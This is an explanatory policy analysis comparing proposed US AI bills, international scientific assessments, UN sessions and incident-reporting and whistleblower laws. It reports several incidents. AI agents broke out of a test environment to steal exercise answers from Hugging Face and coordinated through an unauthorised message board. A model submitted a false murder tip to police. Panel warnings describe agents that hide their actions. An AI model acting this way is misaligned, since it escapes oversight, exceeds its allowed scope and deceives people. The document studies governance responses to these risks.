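Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would test a model and in what would happen if officials did nothing after a bad result. The last row of the table is an inference from how each bill is meant to work.

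| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Can the release be stopped? | Yes, the government may block it | Yes, the model needs approval first | Yes, the secretary may block it |
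| If officials do nothing | The release probably goes ahead | The model stays unreleased | The release probably goes ahead if the model meets federal standards |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to judge each danger without a fixed limit for models. This puts a finding at the fourth degree. According to Policy Gradients, the July version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

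The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, under which a company can't release its model until the regulator decides, so the company will press for a decision. If the regulator had only a power to block releases, a company could release its model while an unsure official put off deciding. Even under licensing, the regulator could approve a model that had done badly in a test, or hold up harmless models for months.

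The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them both before a company used them internally and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the summer's incidents happened during companies' own tests, a stage the EU's AI Act may not cover. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging Face hack. It would give the centre its first real power over companies by letting it enforce limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and a set level of human oversight.

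The bill's main weakness is that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Until then, the secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the testing system meant to inform that decision.

It is uncertain whether any of the three bills will pass. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and could veto a bill.

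### The case for voluntary arrangements

The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made this case when the White House presented the accord, and Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued at the White House that the layers of auditing and control would help the public trust that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

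Speed is probably the best argument on this side. The companies have to form their safety teams and hire their auditors about three months after signing the accord, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take six times as long to start after becoming law. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as they learn something new. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, argues in a press release on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

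Freedman nevertheless supports the FRONTIER Act because it would create a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Even the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. The disagreement is largely about when to legislate and who should do the checking, which is narrower than the speeches suggest.

### The case for a regulator

Supporters of legislation reply that a voluntary system leaves the decision with the company that has the most to lose from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI outputs on "institutional faith" when they could have verifiable evidence. The accord provides for outside audits, but the company hires the auditor and its board receives the report, so the public would still have to take much on trust.

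Hashim and colleagues favour the SAFE AI Act because its standards would bind companies and the government would do the testing itself. Government testing matters because a private verifier that depends on fees from developers has a reason to be lenient, as a company's paid auditor does. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) adds that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry that would have to be built from nothing.

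The same institute warns that a legal requirement for approval before release would be effective only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every major model. An overstretched centre would have to approve models it had barely tested or delay them, which would draw complaints from companies. Congress would therefore have to fund testers as well as write the rule. The institute thinks liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences, but considers it the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

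A weak law could also be worse than none. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A White House that relies on informal pressure could lose some of that leverage if a statute set only minimal requirements for companies.

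Federal law can also override state law, including some states' requirements that developers report incidents. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act grew from, was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would override only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so Congress could now add a federal power to stop a release without giving up existing state protections.

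## The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel work mostly from published research, unlike the British and American institutes. Neither the report nor the panel can compel a government or a company to act. The report reviews the whole field about once a year. The UN panel will do the same, and in September 2026 it also published a brief on a single event, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

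### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The field was changing too quickly for yearly editions alone, so the writers added two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and their risks and one on safeguards. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

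More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated one person. The advisers comment on drafts, as do reviewers from companies, universities and civil society, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts who wrote it had "full discretion over the report's content". Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the report isn't entirely separate from the other warning channels.

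At the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, government delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but afterwards no government can easily say that it disagrees. The International AI Safety Report avoids this line-by-line negotiation, but a government that dislikes a finding can point out that it never agreed to it.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. Its writers can report how often skilled attackers still get around the safeguards on advanced models, but they can't recommend that a government therefore keep such a model off the market. Officials have to make that decision themselves, and it's usually the controversial one.

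### Uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report mostly expresses uncertainty in words and describes disagreements among experts. The 2025 edition, for example, recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but an official can find support in it for almost any decision.

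According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the second edition focuses more narrowly on emerging risks from the most advanced systems and sets out scenarios and forecasts. Scenarios are more useful for planning because a ministry can work out what it would do if AI progress sped up or stalled, though it can't learn from them how likely each one is.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may have no time left to prevent the harm.

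Simple arithmetic shows why waiting is riskier than it looks. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *L* the harm it would do, *s* the share of that harm a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the harm is 100 times the cost of the measure. If the measure would prevent half the harm today, it is worth taking once the probability of the harm, *p*, exceeds 2 per cent. If it would prevent only a tenth of the harm in a year, when the model is already in wide use, *p* has to exceed 10 per cent. Officials who wait for better evidence will therefore need stronger evidence than they would have needed at the start. Waiting makes sense if they expect to learn a lot quickly and the measure will work about as well later, which is more often true of a slow danger than of a sudden one.

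The 2025 edition mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree beforehand on measures that start when certain evidence appears, an arrangement emergency planners would call a trigger. Or developers can be required to show that a model is safe before they release it, which shifts the burden of missing evidence from the public to the company.

The dilemma is also less severe than it can look, because much of the missing evidence about AI already exists in companies' logs. A government with the power to demand that evidence doesn't have to choose between acting blindly and waiting. The European Commission took this approach when it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. The questions required little effort and were useful whether or not the danger turned out to be large.

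### Which governments backed it, and what they did with it

The countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition include Britain, China, India and most of the larger EU members. The United States nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition but not for the 2026 one, which it declined to back. The report makes no recommendations, so backing it commits a government to very little. The refusal therefore probably had more to do with the Trump administration's dislike of international AI governance than with any particular finding. Most of the leading developers are American, so the government best placed to act on the report does not back it.

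No government is publicly known to have restricted a model or opened an investigation because of the report. Its indirect influence is easier to find. In California, an expert group that the governor convened cited the 2025 edition in its report on advanced AI, and legislators drew on the group's report for SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models. Unlike the international writers, the Californian experts could recommend what their own state should do.

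The report's warnings can also be accurate and still change little. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a discussion of the second edition on 20 February 2026, with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the AI Security Institute's then director, Adam Beaumont. Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk because they can run for long periods, use the internet and login credentials, and interact with each other with less human oversight. Less than five months later, OpenAI's agents did most of these things at Hugging Face. The warning had also reached the AI Security Institute, but agents in its own tests still took unsanctioned actions online in late July.

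The February warning was general and gave no company, test or date. An official who took it seriously would have had to work out what to do about it, and nobody had that job.

### The UN panel and its mandate

The UN panel is formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it with resolution 79/325 in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments discuss its findings. The resolution isn't binding, as BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* points out, so a government can ignore the panel without breaking any rule.

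The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. They serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Ressa told the Assembly that the members come from 33 countries and include philosophers, doctors and lawyers as well as computer scientists, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

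The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI and requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a phrase that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) repeats. Within those limits, the panel is fairly free. A UN office provides the secretariat but doesn't direct the scientific work, and the findings don't need UN approval. The panel can publish a short thematic brief whenever it thinks an issue deserves one, without a government request.

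The co-chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year. This guarantees the panel an audience, but there is no minimum number of updates and the Assembly doesn't have to reply. The panel's warnings therefore have the first degree of binding force, like those of the International AI Safety Report.

For its first report, the panel split into seven working groups on subjects such as the science of AI, the economy, security and human rights. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. The report came out at the start of July, less than five months after the members were appointed. Bengio described it as a preliminary assessment, and the first full annual report is due in 2027.

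Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This advice is useful but hard to apply, because readers can't tell from the report how much further most members would have gone. A consensus text may also leave out reassuring findings that only some members accept, though Ressa evidently thought this one had mostly left out alarming ones.

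When the report came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said that the realities it recorded were now "impossible to set aside", according to the United Nations. Governments can still set them aside, but they can no longer easily claim that scientists from other parts of the world disagree.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It summarised the findings in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to loss of control, and the panel found all of them in the breach. They fit the known facts roughly as follows:

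- A misaligned goal, meaning one that the developers didn't intend. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve an exercise, and they set out to steal the answers, as the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, describes it in Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026).
- The capability to pursue it. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to de Mooij (2026), in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports. That is more than two a minute, day and night.
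- An environment that allows it. The barriers between the test and the internet didn't hold.

If all three conditions were necessary, removing any one would have prevented the breach. The environment is the easiest to fix, and the panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. On this reading, the breach was an ordinary security failure, although the intruder was unusual, and better isolation would prevent the next one.

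The panel's graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better isolation only delays the problem, because a more capable agent may get through barriers that stop today's agents. The panel left open whether safeguards designed now will work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

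We can't tell from the breach alone which reading is right. An agent that steals the answers to an exercise might have acquired a goal of its own, or it might be pursuing the high score it was given as a goal, with no regard for the rules. Either kind of agent would break out of a test if that helped, so the difference matters less than it seems. Bengio also stressed that this was not an isolated case. Anthropic's models had entered real outside systems in similar tests, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness alone.

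The panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but it also warned against treating its uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. The warning is the more useful point for officials, because people who want to delay a decision often respond to the evidence dilemma by saying that nobody has proved the danger.

Its proposals were modest, as the mandate requires. The brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, said these practices might not be enough for more capable agents and called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The panel also suggested that countries may increasingly have to treat AI safety as a shared security problem, and not only as something for companies to manage, since a local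 failure can spread across borders. The panel set no deadlines and named no office to act on any of this.

### The Security Council session

Two days after the brief, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France held the presidency that month, and Barrot chaired the session. The Council had held formal meetings on AI before, starting with one that Britain organised in July 2023 and another under the United States in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* also records an informal Council dialogue on AI on 2 September 2026.

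Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every member state, which the General Assembly mostly can't. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

Bengio asked for a good deal more than the brief had. In Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the main demands are that:

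- developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy
- governments license advanced AI, as they do medicines, aviation and nuclear energy
- developers carry liability insurance
- countries agree on a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them

Sam Altman of OpenAI came close to the first demand when he said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted common standards and fast, accurate incident reporting. Companies that apply such a principle to themselves decide whether their own evidence is strong enough, whereas under a licence a regulator would decide, and the company couldn't go ahead without its approval. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed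 starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with ways for states to verify what advanced models can do.

The governments with a veto disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in de Mooij). 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. They add that China called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security, and that Britain's foreign secretary said governments must make sure AI companies are transparent.

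The Council doesn't appear to have decided anything. Accounts of the session describe speeches but mention no resolution or joint statement. A month later, Barrot called the session the first step in an international effort at regulation that would take time but that he thought was irreversible. On 24 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking the Council to agree on common baselines for advanced systems and shared methods to evaluate risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A binding resolution would probably have failed, because the United States opposed global governance and Russia favored national control.

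The session may still have had some effect. It put the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in front of governments that have no other way to question them. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. De Mooij also lists a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents among that week's developments. The two countries reached it outside the channel that was supposed to produce cooperation, and it could matter more than anything said in the Council if they carry it out.

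### An annual review or a rapid brief

The two assessments published in 2026 show what each format is good for. The last row of the table is an inference about how an official might use them.

| | International AI Safety Report, second edition | UN panel's first brief |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Research on general-purpose AI as a whole | One breach, compared with wider research |
| Date | 3 February 2026, a year after the first edition | 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's disclosure |
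| State of the text | Reviewed and final | Advance unedited version |
| Readers | Policymakers in general | World leaders meeting that week, and the press |
| Possible use | Deciding which risks to prepare for | Asking a developer how it isolates agents under test |

OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach on 21 July, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The UN panel published its brief 62 days later, which is slow for an emergency but fairly quick for 40 scientists with other jobs. The EU's scientific panel held its special meeting on the incidents 18 days after the brief appeared. If the International AI Safety Report keeps to its usual schedule, its first full edition to cover the breach will come out in early 2027, more than six months after the breach happened.

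The panel produced the brief quickly, but with incomplete facts. The brief came out ten days before OpenAI announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations, so the panel assessed the breach before the public knew how far the agents might have gone. The panel also can't demand logs from a company, so it presumably relied on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers chose to publish. A second version could correct this, but by then most leaders would have read only the first version or not read the brief at all.

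A yearly review has a different weakness, since its findings about trends are rarely urgent. It can draw on hundreds of studies to identify a slow trend that no single incident reveals, such as agents working for longer without supervision. But officials can agree with such a finding and put it aside until the next edition, which will probably report that the trend has become slightly more worrying.

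The formats work better together. An official who had read the February edition would have recognized the July breach as part of a pattern, and the brief gave that official a concrete case to cite. The brief obliges nobody to act, but a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel can rest on published evidence. If panel members had also suspected that OpenAI's model posed a risk to the EU, they could have attached the brief to an alert about it, and the alert would have started a two-week deadline for the AI Office.

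### Whether advice should stop short of prescription

The case for making no policy recommendations is that it keeps the science out of political fights. Scientists nominated by rival governments can agree that AI agents sometimes hide their actions, even if their governments would never agree on a licensing system. The UN panel's 40 members reached consensus across national lines on the overwhelming majority of issues, which Ressa found easier than she had expected. The panel's independence had been contentious during the negotiations to create it, because many developing countries depend on AI systems that they did not build and can't inspect. At the June briefing, Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of 134 developing countries, supported the panel as a source of evidence. If the panel had recommended policies, the bloc might have supported some even more strongly and others much less.

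If the panel recommended policies, governments would also want a say in the text. It would probably take longer to produce and be vaguer, and a country that opposed a policy would have a reason to attack the evidence for it. As it is, the United States and Russia could reject Bengio's licensing proposal in the Council without disputing anything in the panel's brief.

The argument that avoiding recommendations keeps governments' support is weaker than it was in 2025. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report had the same rule against recommendations, but the United States backed only one of them. It also voted against appointing the UN panel's members, when the panel had not yet published anything. Avoiding recommendations didn't keep the support of the country that matters most. It may well have kept the support of China and many others, but a government can more easily support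 a report on advanced AI when few or none of the findings concern its own companies.

A more basic complaint from critics of pure advice is that nobody has to act on it, not even governments that welcome it. After the February edition, no minister had to say whether agents with internet access were a problem for their country, and after the September brief, none had to say what they would do about it.

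But making recommendations wouldn't fix this by itself. A recommendation is just as easy to ignore if no one is responsible for responding to it. Bengio made very clear proposals in his speech to the Council, but no government had to answer them.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handles the problem better. Its expert panels assess the science, and the parties must reassess their controls in light of the findings at least every four years. The scientists don't need to prescribe anything, because the treaty sets out who has to decide and when. Ozone was an easier case, with fewer products involved and substitutes within reach, but a small version of the same rule would suit the UN panel. Governments could promise to state within, say, 60 days of a thematic brief what they intend to do about it, even if they intend to do nothing. That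 would raise the brief from the first degree of binding force to the third without changing the panel's mandate.

### One person in three channels

Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. He also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for providers. He holds so many of these roles because few scientists are both as well known and as willing to spend time on committees.

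The overlap is useful because someone who sits on all three bodies can keep them from duplicating work and tell each what the others have published. An alert from the EU panel needs 31 votes, of which he has only one, and dozens of experts on the other two bodies can disagree with him.

It does reduce how much an official should infer when the channels agree. Suppose that each body has a 20 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about the same model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three do so is

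0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than 1 per cent. If all three follow the same judgment, the chance stays at 20 per cent. The true figure is somewhere in between, since the bodies share more than one person. They read the same studies, depend on the same companies' disclosures and draw on the same fairly small group of specialists. The same reasoning applies to dangers they might all overlook, which is arguably worse, because nobody will notice the silence.

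Damage to one channel's credibility can also spread to the others. Bengio argued for licensing in a speech, and news reports introduced him as the UN panel's co-chair, although the panel as a body has not endorsed licensing. A government that dislikes licensing could use the speech to dismiss the panel as partisan, and then dismiss the report and the EU's alerts for the same reason. Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and in the speech he called for international agreements to promote technical work of that kind. He may be right that such work is needed, but a chair who stayed out of policy would be harder to dismiss as partisan.

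If the EU panel made Bengio a rapporteur and he read OpenAI's internal documents, confidentiality would prevent him from telling the UN panel what was in them, even if its next brief was going to contain an error. He would have to keep quiet or withdraw from that part of the work, and withdrawing might itself reveal something confidential.

None of this requires him to resign. The EU panel could choose other members as rapporteurs for cases that the UN panel is also studying. The EU panel's alerts could cite the underlying tests and logs as well as the UN panel's conclusions, so that the AI Office can see how much of the evidence is new.

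## Incident reports from developers and tips from insiders

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can cover an incident only after the company publishes what went wrong. Incident-reporting laws should shorten this delay by requiring developers to tell an authority. If a company doesn't report an incident, an employee may still send a tip, and some laws protect employees who do.

### Four sets of reporting rules

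Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines for these reports.

In the United States, the duty to report incidents comes from state law. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has an incident-reporting law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

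| | AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The same | Those above 10^26 operations | Those above 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of EU fundamental-rights obligations | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Nearly the same four |
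| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
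| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Recipient's duty | None specified | None specified | Review the report | Oversee compliance and publish annual reports |

The code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A signatory that misses these deadlines isn't fined under the code, but the Commission could treat the delay as a breach of Article 55.

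The American definitions are much narrower than the European ones. Under SB 53, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
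- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York's four categories are much the same, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

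Under these thresholds, if spies stole the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the first category would not require a report. An AI agent's cyberattack that caused $900 million of damage but injured nobody would probably not require one either. Under the EU's code, both would most likely be serious cybersecurity breaches, and the provider would have five days to report them.

The penalties also differ greatly. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty is 0.005 per cent of revenue in California and 3 per cent in the EU. California's penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a large enough model has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

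eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports the figures for New York's penalties. Only the state can seek them, because the act gives private parties no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

### What the authority does with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares the state for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It must review every report a developer sends, but SB 53 sets no deadline and doesn't require it to answer. It may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but it can't order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

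Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to report or for breaking its own published safety framework. A company that followed its framework and reported a terrible incident on the fifteenth day would have met its main duties under the act. The act therefore requires a set action from the developer (the fifth degree of binding force) but requires the state only to process the report (the second degree).

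New York's incident reports go to the Department of Financial Services, which is better placed to follow up. It already regulates banks and insurers, which must notify it of certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, so its staff know how to question a company that has just had one. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the department's new office will enforce parts of the RAISE Act against large developers, and the attorney general will enforce others. The office can also make rules, but it doesn't appear to be required to act on any particular report.

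Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office may use its powers in response, but it doesn't have to. By contrast, when the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as some of those used in hiring, reports a serious incident under Article 73, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days. The Act has no such requirement for incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models, although these could affect far more people.

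The Commission can follow up on reports to the AI Office, and it looked into the case after receiving the one about OpenAI's agents and a German website. The AI Office could also show a report to the scientific panel, whose members could base a qualified alert on it, but neither Article 55 nor Article 90 requires the office to share it.

### Tips and complaints to the AI Office

The AI Office has tools for three groups: whistleblowers, downstream providers and other people with a complaint.

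The whistleblower tool has been open since November 2025 to people with a professional connection to a provider. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also stay anonymous and still receive questions from the AI Office through a secure inbox, which helps because a first tip is often too vague to act on. If someone reports that a team skipped a containment check in June, for example, the office would need to ask which check and which model.

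A downstream provider is a company that builds its own product on another company's model, such as a legal assistant that runs on GPT. It may notice a change in the model's behavior before the model's developer does. Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives it the right to lodge a complaint, which must name the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and explain which rule the developer allegedly broke. A qualified alert has similar requirements, but a complaint needs no vote and lacks the alert's two-week deadline.

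Other people have a right under Article 85 to complain to a national market surveillance authority. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so the authority would have to ask the Commission to act. The AI Office's complaint tool is quicker, but the Act doesn't oblige the office to open a case.

California's portal is simpler. Developers and the public both use it, and both can submit reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it can leave a victim's report unread even if the company decided not to report the incident.

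### Who is safe to speak

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. If a company dismisses someone after they make a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. National authorities normally have three months to tell the person what they have done about the report, or six in justified cases. This deadline doesn't formally bind the AI Office, because the Directive imposes it on member states.

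The Directive protects people who report breaches of law, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but can't point to a rule the company has broken has less protection. Article 55 helps because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach.

California's law covers reports of danger directly, but it protects far fewer people. It applies to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer in another department who finds an alarming log probably doesn't. Critics in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blame late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that a company has broken the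 law.

Covered employees get fairly strong protection. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues.

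SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send each person who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done. But it doesn't require the attorney general to reply to employees who report to the state.

The two systems leave a gap for the people who probably know most, the leading developers' researchers, many of whom work in California. If one of them sent a tip to the AI Office, SB 53's protection would not clearly apply, because its list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators. The EU Directive works through the national laws of member states, and a European court could do little about a dismissal in San Francisco. The researcher would be safer telling California's attorney general, who may pass the report to the federal government but has no express power under SB 53 to send it to the AI Office.

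### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description in the area" at the time. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The company had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

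The tip did little harm because it went to the spam folder and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so this may have been luck. Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. The fixed deadlines in the four instruments apply only to those last nine days, because they run from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. The table is based on three assumptions: the tip was reportable, New York's law was already in force, and that law counts from discovery, as California's does.

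| Rule | Last day, counted from discovery on 28 September | Last day if the clock had started on 18 July |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 1 October | 21 July |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 3 October | 23 July |
| EU code, harm to health, property or rights, 15 days | 13 October | 2 August |
| SB 53, 15 days | 13 October | 2 August |

Only Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, so a regulator could dispute whether nine days was "undue delay". Anthropic told the police soon enough to meet California's deadline but too late for New York's.

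But the tip almost certainly wasn't reportable under any of them. Nobody died or was injured, and the model deceived the police, not its developer, so none of SB 53's four categories fits. The RAISE Act has similar categories and doesn't take effect until January 2027. Under the EU rules, filling in a public web form is hardly a cybersecurity breach, and a message in a spam folder did no serious harm. The American laws also may not cover Haiku 4.5 at all, because it is one of Anthropic's smaller models and may have needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

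Even if the police had believed the tip, arrested an innocent man and held him for a week, the case would still fall outside SB 53 unless somebody was physically hurt. In an EU country, the provider might have to report a similar case as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, if the model's false statement had led to the arrest.

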